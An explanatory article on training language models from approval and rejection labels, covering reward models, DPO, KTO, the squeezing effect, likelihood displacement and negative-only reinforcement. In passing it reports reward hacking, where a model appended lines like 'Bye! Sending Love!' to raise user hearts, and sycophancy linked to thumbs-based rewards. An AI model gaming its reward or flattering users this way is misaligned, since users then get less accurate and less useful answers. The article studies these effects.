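# Learning from human approval and rejection labels in the training of AI models

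## Approval and rejection labels, and how they train a model

Developers build a chat model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and during supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Later stages adjust the model using judgements of finished answers, which come in two main forms. A *preference pair* is two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. An *approval label* marks a single output as good for its prompt, and a *rejection label* marks it as bad, without comparing it to another output. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers collect approval and rejection labels.

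Most research has used pairs. According to *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the standard academic datasets contain pairs because the training methods that had worked best needed them. Explanations of single labels therefore usually start with what they lack compared with pairs.

### What one press of a button records

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Sydney", and the user presses thumbs down. The developer receives a record containing the prompt, the output and one bit that marks approval or rejection. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes records with a similar structure at Meta. Each contains up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the model's output, and a mark for whether the user left a heart reaction. A zero means only that the user left no heart, so it is weaker evidence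 of disapproval than a rejection label.

An approval or rejection label doesn't record the reason for the verdict, the size of the fault or a better answer. This hardly matters for a one-word answer, but it does for a 600-word one, because a user who found one wrong date and a user who hated the whole answer leave the same label. Preference pairs have some of the same gaps. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that a pair's label is also binary, so it doesn't show whether the preferred answer was slightly better or much better. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) adds that comparisons also leave out the rater's reasons. A pair does at least contain an answer the rater liked more, though both answers may be wrong, as Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

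### The terms, on a model with three answers

The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. Real policies spread probability over an enormous number of outputs, but an invented one with three possible answers to the Australia question is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Output | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Reward | Advantage |
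|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.182 | 0.9 | +0.26 |
| "Sydney" | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.288 | 0.2 | −0.44 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.24 |

A *log-probability* is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives an output. A language model produces text token by token, so the probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Three tokens at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.36. Over hundreds of tokens the product becomes too small to work with, so training code adds the logarithms instead, here −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. A log-probability of zero would mean the output was certain. "Sydney", at 0.3, has a log-probability of −1.20, and learning from a rejection of it roughly means lowering that number.

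The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before this stage of training, that developers use to measure change. The log-ratio column gives the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the reference model's. It is positive when training has made the output more likely.

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and is zero when the distributions are identical. Here it is 0.6 × 0.182 + 0.3 × (−0.288) + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.023. A policy with 0.9 on "Canberra" and 0.05 on each of the others would have a KL divergence of 0.39.

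A *reward model* is a separate model, trained on human labels to predict the verdict a person would give. The reward column holds its predicted chances of approval. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, they average 0.64. The bolder policy would average 0.84, but developers rarely maximise reward alone. They subtract a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the reference model, and maximise

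$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the price. At $\beta = 0.1$ the bolder policy wins, 0.80 to 0.64. At $\beta = 1$ it loses, 0.45 to 0.62.

A *baseline* is a number subtracted from a reward before training, so that training reinforces only outputs that score above it. All three rewards in the table are positive, so without a baseline, an update on a sampled "Sydney" would make "Sydney" more likely. Subtracting the policy's average reward of 0.64 gives the *advantage*, which is how much better an output is than the current policy's average for the same prompt. "Sydney" has an advantage of −0.44, so it becomes less likely, and even "I don't know" does too.

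Data are *on-policy* when the outputs come from the current model and *off-policy* when they come from an older or different one. A hundred answers sampled from the policy in the table would include about 30 that say "Sydney", and a hundred from the reference model would include about 40. Training on the reference model's answers would therefore use about a third more rejections on a mistake the current model already makes less often. The term is looser for preference data, which Lambert notes people call on-policy if it comes from the current family of models.

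How recent the prompts are also appears to matter. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model twice for Meta's social chat products, once on prompts from the latest model's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. Learned reward models supplied the scores. In a live test, the model trained on the newer prompts scored 10.6% higher on the company's measure of how deeply users engage.

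### Training a reward model first

Labels can reach the policy by way of a reward model. For single labels this is an ordinary classifier. It gives each prompt and output a score $u(x,y)$, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the score into a probability of approval. Training minimises

$$-\big[s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big],$$

with $s = 1$ for an approval and $s = 0$ for a rejection. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of approval, and a score of 2 to 88%.

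For preference pairs the usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of a comparison:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ is the other. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the negative logarithm of this probability over the collected pairs.

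The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 5 and 4 predict exactly the same choices as rewards of −5 and −6, so no number of compared pairs can determine the reward at which an output becomes good. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Nvidia, gives an example. Its best Bradley–Terry reward model gave benchmark outputs scores between −33.5 and about 2.7, which are meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt. Another reward model in the paper, trained on human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, gave scores mostly within the rating range, and a 4 from it could be read on its own as "perfectly helpful".

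Once it has a reward model, the developer samples outputs from the policy, scores them and updates the policy to favour outputs with high scores. Han and colleagues did this with heart reactions. They assembled a million examples, raising the share with hearts from about 0.1% to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict hearts. They then optimised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against that classifier and two reward models built from expert annotators' pairs, one for helpfulness and one for safety, with weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. In live tests, a weight of 0.1 on the heart classifier raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%.

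The larger gain also came with a larger drop in helpfulness, as scored by the helpfulness reward model. When training went too far, the policy began ending its responses with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

Nie and colleagues also trained classifiers on thumbs and other user reactions, but decided against using them as a direct reward. Users tended to skip the button after an early clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so the thumbs-up classifier came to favour long answers over asking what the user meant. The ratio of positive to negative labels also differed between kinds of conversation, so the classifier could score well by recognising the kind. The classifier therefore learned when people press buttons as well as what they think of the answer.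 The team instead used the thumbs-up classifier to help select examples for further fine-tuning.

### Putting the labels straight into the loss

A developer can also skip the reward model and write the labels into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for pairs. Its derivation starts from the KL-penalised objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form:

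$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible output, which is hopeless. But the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left contains only log-probabilities that the developer can read off the two models:

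$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Say a rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney", and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. The loss falls to 0.670 for the policy in the table and 0.569 for the bolder policy. It reaches zero only when the gap between the two log-ratios is infinite, even if the rater's preference was slight. Kim and colleagues give this as a reason why such training overfits.

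A single label comes without a second output, so $Z(x)$ doesn't cancel, and a direct loss needs something else to compare the output with. Ethayarajh and colleagues' method, KTO, uses an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. They also tried a cruder method, in which they split human preference pairs, gave each preferred output a reward of +1 and each dispreferred one −1, and trained on these rewards with an offline variant of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With GPT-4 as the judge, this matched DPO on every model they tried except the largest, at 30 billion parameters, though it was sensitive to its settings. The result suggests that binary rewards can provide much of the information needed for training. However, the labels came from people who had seen two outputs, which makes this an easier test than training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels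 for single outputs.

### Why developers use single labels

The main advantage of approval and rejection labels is that users produce them in the normal course of using a model. Lambert describes a positive or negative mark on a specific response as one of the most common ways to collect feedback on deployed models. This doesn't require the developer to generate a second response or the user to read one. Few users leave labels, but a heavily used model can still collect enough of them. Han and colleagues report one heart reaction per thousand messages, and at that rate a billion messages yield a million labels.

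Paid comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert describes a vendor contract of about $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, as a smaller one. Ethayarajh and colleagues say single labels are cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant, but give no price. Part of the saving comes from needing fewer judgments, since five outputs for a prompt need only five labels, while comparing every pair would take ten comparisons.

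Another reason, according to Han and colleagues, is that annotators working from written guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Users' feedback was correlated with whether they kept using the product. When the share of thumbs-down feedback on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 7% lower. This doesn't establish causation, and returning to a product is a weak measure of having been well served by it. OpenAI has also trained on such labels. *Expanding on sycophancy* lists a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data among the changes in an April 2025 ChatGPT update. That signal may have contributed to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

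### Do people judge alike when they rate and when they compare?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether people express the same opinions when they rate answers singly as when they compare them. If they did, the choice between the two formats would depend only on cost. The study used ratings from 1 to 7, a finer scale than thumbs up or down. Alpaca-7B, a small model of the time, wrote several answers to each of a range of instructions. Thirteen crowdworkers rated 1,000 answers one at a time. Thirteen others saw the same answers as 500 pairs and chose one from each pair or called the two equal. Four workers judged each item, and the comparison between formats combined the verdicts of three. The researchers then treated the higher-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one and checked these implied preferences against the direct choices.

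Workers' ratings of single answers and direct comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, did both tasks on 42,000 pairs, its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58%. The researchers explain the disagreement by saying that the answers in those pairs were closer in quality and that people paid attention to different things in each format. When the two formats picked different winners, the answers' ratings were 1.28 points apart, compared with 1.58 when they picked the same winner. In one example of the difference in attention, the instruction set strict rules for writing a fill-in-the-blank question, and both answers broke them. Workers who compared the answers mostly chose the livelier one, and one worker called the other "kind of boring". Workers who rated answers singly checked them against the rules and gave the livelier one a 2 and the other a 4.

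The headline figure overstates the conflict between ratings and direct choices. In 14.2% of the human pairs, one answer was ahead on ratings and the other was ahead in the direct choice. Most of the other disagreements were ties under one format and a choice under the other. Different people also did the two tasks, and people disagree even on the same task. When the researchers compared one worker's choices with the combined choices of three others, giving half credit where only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Under the same scoring, the results in their table give about 63% agreement between the formats. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because combined verdicts are steadier than one worker's and should agree more, so the format probably still has some effect.

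The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When human judges compared answers, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When judges rated answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

Later work suggests that the two formats complement each other. Wang and colleagues had the same annotators rate two answers and then state a preference, and the rating gap correlated with the preference at 0.90. Seeing both answers while rating them surely raised that correlation. Still, 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings showed a consistent preference, which the rating scale was too coarse to capture. Reward models trained on ratings and on preferences scored about the same on a standard benchmark (93.0 and 92.7, respectively),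 provided that the preference labels included how strong each preference was.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same 15 experts compare and rate the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more when comparing (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when rating (0.697), and the ratings supplied the absolute level that comparisons could not. Paintings differ from chatbot answers, but the reason for using comparisons for order and ratings for absolute level follows from the Bradley–Terry formula in any domain.

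Comparisons have their own weaknesses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges instead of people. Adding an irrelevant feature, such as a more assertive tone, to the losing answer reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of those implied by absolute scores.

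None of these studies collected simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels. A two-level scale must produce ties far more often than a seven-level one. If people approve 80% of outputs, two outputs drawn at random get the same label about two-thirds of the time. In exchange, each label records whether a person judged the output good or bad, but using that judgment to train a model raises three questions. The first is how much weight to give approvals and rejections, since every preference pair has one winner and one loser, while a set of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels may contain ten approvals per rejection or the reverse. The second is what to compare the policy's output against when the record contains no second output. The third is what happens when people are judging the same model that their labels are changing.

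## How an approval and a rejection each change a model

An approval and a rejection of equal weight don't have equal and opposite effects on a model's probabilities. The difference comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the raw score, or *logit*, of output $v$, then

$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others. Real models apply the softmax one token at a time, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with whole answers.

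### One label, three answers

The plainest way to learn from an approval of output $y$ is to raise its log-probability, which is $z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$. The first term depends only on the logit of $y$. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $z_v$ is $-\pi_v$. One training step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta \times \begin{cases} 1 - \pi_y & \text{if } v = y \\ -\pi_v & \text{if } v \neq y. \end{cases}$$

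A rejection reverses the signs.

Suppose a worse model, asked the same question about Australia's capital, gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.60, "Canberra" 0.30 and "Melbourne" 0.10. If a misinformed user approves "Sydney" and the step size is 1, the three logits change by +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1. Each new probability is the old one times $e$ to the power of its logit change, divided by the sum of these products for all three answers.

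| Label | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | "Melbourne" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Approve "Sydney" | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Approve "Canberra" | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Reject "Sydney" | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Reject "Melbourne" | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

An approval specifies which output should become more likely, while a rejection specifies only which should become less likely. The model's existing probabilities then determine how the freed probability is divided among the other outputs. Rejecting "Sydney" as the capital of Australia frees 0.16, and "Canberra" gets 0.14 of it because the model already gave it a higher probability than "Melbourne". If "Melbourne" had been more likely than "Canberra", the same correct rejection would mostly have strengthened another wrong answer.

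The last row is stranger. "Melbourne" is wrong and deserves its rejection, yet the rejection makes the wrong answer "Sydney" more likely and the right answer less likely. The logit of "Canberra" does rise, by 0.3, but that of "Sydney" rises by 0.6, and only the differences between logits matter. For a small step, rejecting $y$ raises the probability of another output $v$ only if

$$\pi_v > \sum_u \pi_u^2 - \pi_y.$$

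The sum of squares here is 0.46. Rejecting "Melbourne" puts the threshold at 0.36, so "Canberra", which is below it, loses probability. Rejecting "Sydney" puts the threshold below zero, so both other answers gain probability. The threshold is highest when the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs and the rejected output was already unlikely. In that case, the rejection mainly raises the probability of the output that was already most likely.

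### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the *squeezing effect* and looked for it in language models. They drew 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH, where people chose the better answer, and 5,000 from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. During training, they measured the log-probabilities of many answers to 500 of the prompts, including rewordings of the preferred and rejected answers.

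An approval also affects outputs that no one has judged. During the imitation stage, which works like training on approvals alone, the preferred answers became steadily more likely, while their rewordings became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Preferred answers to other training questions also became more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may be one source of hallucination, since the model can give an answer that belongs to a different question.

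Ren and Sutherland found that every kind of answer they tracked became less likely during DPO, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability had gone, they tracked the sequence formed by the model's most likely token at each position. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Imitation training had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers more slowly, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland think the growing concentration of probability on them could explain why some models start repeating phrases.

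The answers in these datasets came from people or other models, so the model being trained often gave the rejected ones a low probability even before DPO. If that was the cause, making them more likely before DPO should weaken the effect. Ren and Sutherland tested this by first training a model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers. Other answers then lost probability more slowly during DPO. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude 3. On-policy data should help for the same reason, because a model rarely samples outputs to which it gives a very low probability.

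DPO shrinks its updates on pairs that the model already separates well. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, this often isn't enough to control the push from an "easy negative", a rejected output that the model already separated from good ones. The softmax arithmetic doesn't require a pair, so single rejection labels should also cause the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds the same kind of downward push in reinforcement learning and in methods that make a model forget material.

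### When the preferred answer loses as well

In the three-answer example, training on a pair shouldn't make the preferred answer less likely. The approval lowers the logit of the uninvolved answer and the rejection raises it by the same amount, leaving a net push of +1 on the preferred answer's logit and −1 on the rejected answer's. Language models behave differently for two reasons. They compute all their logits from shared internal features, and two long answers soon diverge, so their later tokens follow different text and the pushes no longer cancel.

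Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where training widens the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs but makes both less likely. They showed it by using DPO to train models on one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

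Their explanation starts with how a model represents each token as a list of numbers, with similar lists for tokens that have similar meanings. The update pushes the model in the direction of the difference between the preferred token's list and the rejected token's. With "No" and "Never", subtracting one list from the other removes most of what they share, including much of the negative meaning, and the remainder can point towards "Yes". Displacement isn't always harmful. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were other spellings of "yes".

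The same thing happened with full answers in a safety test. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two answers to a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model, not a person, marked refusals as preferable, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the least similar representations in the model, the refusal rate no longer fell sharply.

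These experiments all used pairs. Razin and colleagues leave open whether KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues' method for single labels, has the same problem. The mechanism gives some reason to expect that it does, because a lone rejection of one refusal should also make similar refusals less likely, and no approval accompanies it to raise their probability again.

### Training on only one kind of label

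Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) completely separated approvals from rejections in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Their labels came from a program rather than human raters. It compared each final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer and returned +1 or −1.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. The model wrote eight solutions for each problem. One copy of each model learned only from its correct solutions and another only from its wrong ones, both without a KL penalty. Other copies learned from both kinds, using PPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt.

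The main measure was Pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows whether a model can still find a correct solution if it gets many attempts. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a harder competition, were:

| Training | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME Pass@1 | AIME Pass@256 |
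|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training on wrong answers alone produced most of the gain in accuracy and left Pass@256 on MATH unchanged. Training on correct answers alone also improved accuracy, but the model then failed some problems that the untrained model could solve within 256 attempts. A third test, AMC23, showed the same pattern, with a Pass@256 of 92.5 after correct-only training and 100 after wrong-only training. The AIME results are weaker evidence because the competition has 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 46.7 amounts to two problems.

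The models' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread probability across possible outputs, fits these results. It dropped quickly under correct-only training, stayed close to the untrained model's level under wrong-only training, and was between the two under PPO and GRPO.

Qwen3-4B has a mode in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. On MATH, wrong-only training reached 94.0 at Pass@1 and 98.0 at Pass@64. GRPO reached 93.9 and 98.2, and the original model with its reasoning mode on scored 94.5 and 97.8. Correct-only training did not improve the model and lowered its results on MATH and AMC23. Since the original model could already score this well with its reasoning mode on, the rejections probably brought out an existing ability rather than teaching it new mathematics.

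#### Why the results differ

As Zhu and colleagues write them, the two training objectives differ only by a constant, because one raises the probability of a correct answer, the other lowers the probability of a wrong one, and those probabilities add up to one. In the three-answer example, the policy produces "Canberra" 30% of the time, and approving it each time changes the three logits by −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03 on average. Rejecting "Sydney" and "Melbourne" whenever they come up changes the logits by the same average amounts.

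The difference in results must therefore come from how training works in practice, with eight samples per problem and several updates on each batch. One likely cause is that correct-only training keeps updating the model on problems it already solves every time, while wrong-only training does not. If the model can solve such a problem by several methods, correct-only training reinforces whichever ones it happened to sample. Those methods then become more likely to be sampled again, and over many rounds a few can crowd out the rest.

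Zhu and colleagues add that rejections do little damage to basic knowledge. A wrong solution is full of ordinary words and correct grammar, but a rejection pushes each token down in proportion to one minus its probability, so tokens the model was nearly certain of hardly change in probability. The model avoids squeezing here mostly because it seldom samples unlikely tokens. The paper's analysis also multiplies each push by the token's own probability, which would make rejecting an unlikely token almost harmless, but its training objective divides by the old policy's probability, which cancels that factor at the start of each round of updates.

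#### How far the result extends

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models, again using a checker to label the answers. On the Qwen2.5 mathematics model, either kind of label alone raised the training reward, but both together raised it more. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, either kind alone made performance worse. Qwen3-8B-Base, when trained only on correct answers, began guessing the answer without working it out. When trained only on wrong answers, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled characters, because training kept moving probability from its likely tokens to others, some of them irrelevant.

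Tang and colleagues also varied the penalty on individual tokens in wrong answers. The model's entropy rose when they increased the penalty on tokens it gave a high probability, and fell when they increased the penalty on tokens it gave a low probability, as expected from the three-answer arithmetic.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics. They found that performance declined when they trained a model only on wrong answers for hundreds of steps, and that adding approvals at a low weight avoided the decline.

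Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels differ from a checker's verdicts in ways that could change the result. The checker judged every solution, and the policy had barely changed since writing it. Users label only a small share of answers, often from an older model, and the two objectives are no longer equal when labels are missing or outputs come from elsewhere. A checker's −1 nearly always means a wrong final answer, while a user may reject a correct one for its tone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH problems on its first attempt before any training, so probability taken from wrong answers could move to correct ones. That may not happen with a request the model can't yet handle. A high Pass@256 is most useful when something can pick out the correct attempt, but a chatbot user usually sees only one.

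Zhu and colleagues point out that when a learned reward model replaces the checker, the same output can count as an approval in a weak batch and a rejection in a strong one, because training code often uses the batch average as the baseline.

### Which wrong answers teach the most

A rejection applies to a whole output, but the fault may lie in a small part of it. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to imitate 19,000 long solutions whose final answers were wrong, and it scored 41.7% on the AIME 2024 competition. The same base model scored 52.8% after imitating 19,000 solutions with correct final answers, and the standard instruction-tuned version scored 10%. Long wrong solutions evidently contain many sound steps and useful habits, such as checking earlier work, and a rejection that penalises every token equally makes those less likely too.

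This suggests that a model should learn more from a rejection when its output is close to right, because the label then points to a narrower fault. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this on multiple-choice science questions. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on wrong ones, then scored each option by subtracting the second copy's log-probability from the first's. Training on correct answers alone raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. Adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%, and most of the gain came within the first few hundred examples. Going from 64 wrong answers to 128 added almost 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than one.

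A further experiment varied the source of the wrong answers. Near misses were other options for the same question, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?". Irrelevant answers came from different science questions, and unrelated ones, such as "is playing the piano", came from another test. Near misses raised accuracy the most, by 15 points over training on correct answers alone. Even unrelated text raised it by 4 points, to 70%.

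The size of that advantage may not carry over to a chatbot. The second copy learned to produce wrong answers so that the scoring rule could subtract them. That is different from making the model that answers users less likely to give them, and the combined system can't easily write text. The second copy may also have learned how test writers phrase wrong options. On HellaSwag, the other test used, a language model had written the wrong options, and accuracy rose from 85% to 96%.

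Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near misses on models that write full solutions. They trained a separate model to produce wrong solutions with convincing reasoning, then used these as the rejected solutions in DPO pairs. An answer check determined which solutions were wrong, and a reward model and an AI judge rated how convincing they were. Across seven benchmarks and three models, training with the convincing wrong solutions gave average scores 0.8 to 4.4 points higher than training with ordinary ones. Compared with no DPO, the convincing solutions raised scores by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, while the ordinary ones lowered scores for all three models. The choice of what to reject can therefore determine whether further training helps or hurts.

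The near-miss results seem to conflict with the finding of Razin and colleagues that similar pairs cause the most displacement. In the safety test, most pairs contained two refusals, and the preference between them had nothing to do with safety. In a near-miss pair, the two solutions can be very similar, but the preference depends on which one is correct. The model might also plausibly write a near miss, which makes squeezing less severe. These differences are only a possible explanation, because no experiment here varies the similarity of the answers separately from the relevance of the preference.

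### Are rejections more informative by nature?

Results like Zhu and colleagues' have prompted a broader claim. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that rejections are structurally better training signals than approvals or preferences, and that developers should put more effort into learning what people reject. The paper presents no new experiments. Its argument has four premises:

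1. What people prefer depends on context and on many qualities at once, such as accuracy, tone and length, and the ideal level of each depends on the others. No finite set of examples can specify it.
2. Errors are discrete. It is possible to check each one separately, and it remains an error in any context, so a developer could in principle list them all.
3. In Karl Popper's philosophy of science, one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirmations proves it. In the same way, a rejection decisively excludes a region of possible outputs, while an approval only weakly indicates one good point.
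4. Prohibitions accumulate without conflict. Each one shrinks the space of allowed outputs, until nearly anything left is acceptable.

The first two premises compare a choice between answers with a description of a specific fault. A thumbs down is neither, since it doesn't record what was wrong. Users also reject answers for their tone or length, qualities that Cheng calls dependent on context. When a rater sorts outputs into good and bad, the bad set is as hard to specify as the good one, because each contains whatever the other leaves out.

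Popper's asymmetry concerns general claims, such as "this model never makes mistakes". It doesn't apply to a claim about a single output, which a thumbs up settles as firmly as a thumbs down. How much information either label provides depends on the question. If a question has 1,000 equally plausible answers and only one is right, approving the right one removes all the uncertainty, which is about 10 bits of information. Rejecting a wrong one leaves 999 candidates and provides about 0.0014 bits. On a yes-or-no question, the two labels are equally informative.

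There are far more than 1,000 possible long answers to a question, so excluding one achieves almost nothing unless the model generalises from it. Cheng would reply that it does, because pretraining has already given it a sense of which answers are plausible. The experiments on wrong answers support this for mathematics and science questions. But models generalise from approvals too. Ren and Sutherland found that rewordings of preferred answers briefly gained probability. The advantage of rejection therefore depends on what the model already knows and can't come from the logic of rejection alone.

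A training step only changes an output's probability, and later steps can reverse the change, so a rejection is not the permanent prohibition that the premise about accumulation requires. A rejection can also make a worse output more likely, as when rejecting "Melbourne" raised the probability of "Sydney", or when training on pairs of refusals led to harmful answers. Even if the prohibitions were permanent, an empty answer would break very few of them. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and would reserve rejections for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. That narrower proposal is easier to defend because faults of those kinds can often be checked.

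The experimental support is weaker than Cheng's paper suggests. Zhu and colleagues' two objectives are equivalent in theory, so their result can't show that wrong answers contain more information than right ones, and Tang and colleagues found that training only on wrong answers failed for some models. KTO learns from both approvals and rejections. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that Cheng also cites, has a model revise its answers to fit written principles, then trains it on the revised answers as examples of what to say. Cheng also predicts that models with more knowledge of what to avoid will write shorter answers, but in Tang and colleagues' experiments, training on wrong answers alone made responses longer, and training on correct ones made them shorter.

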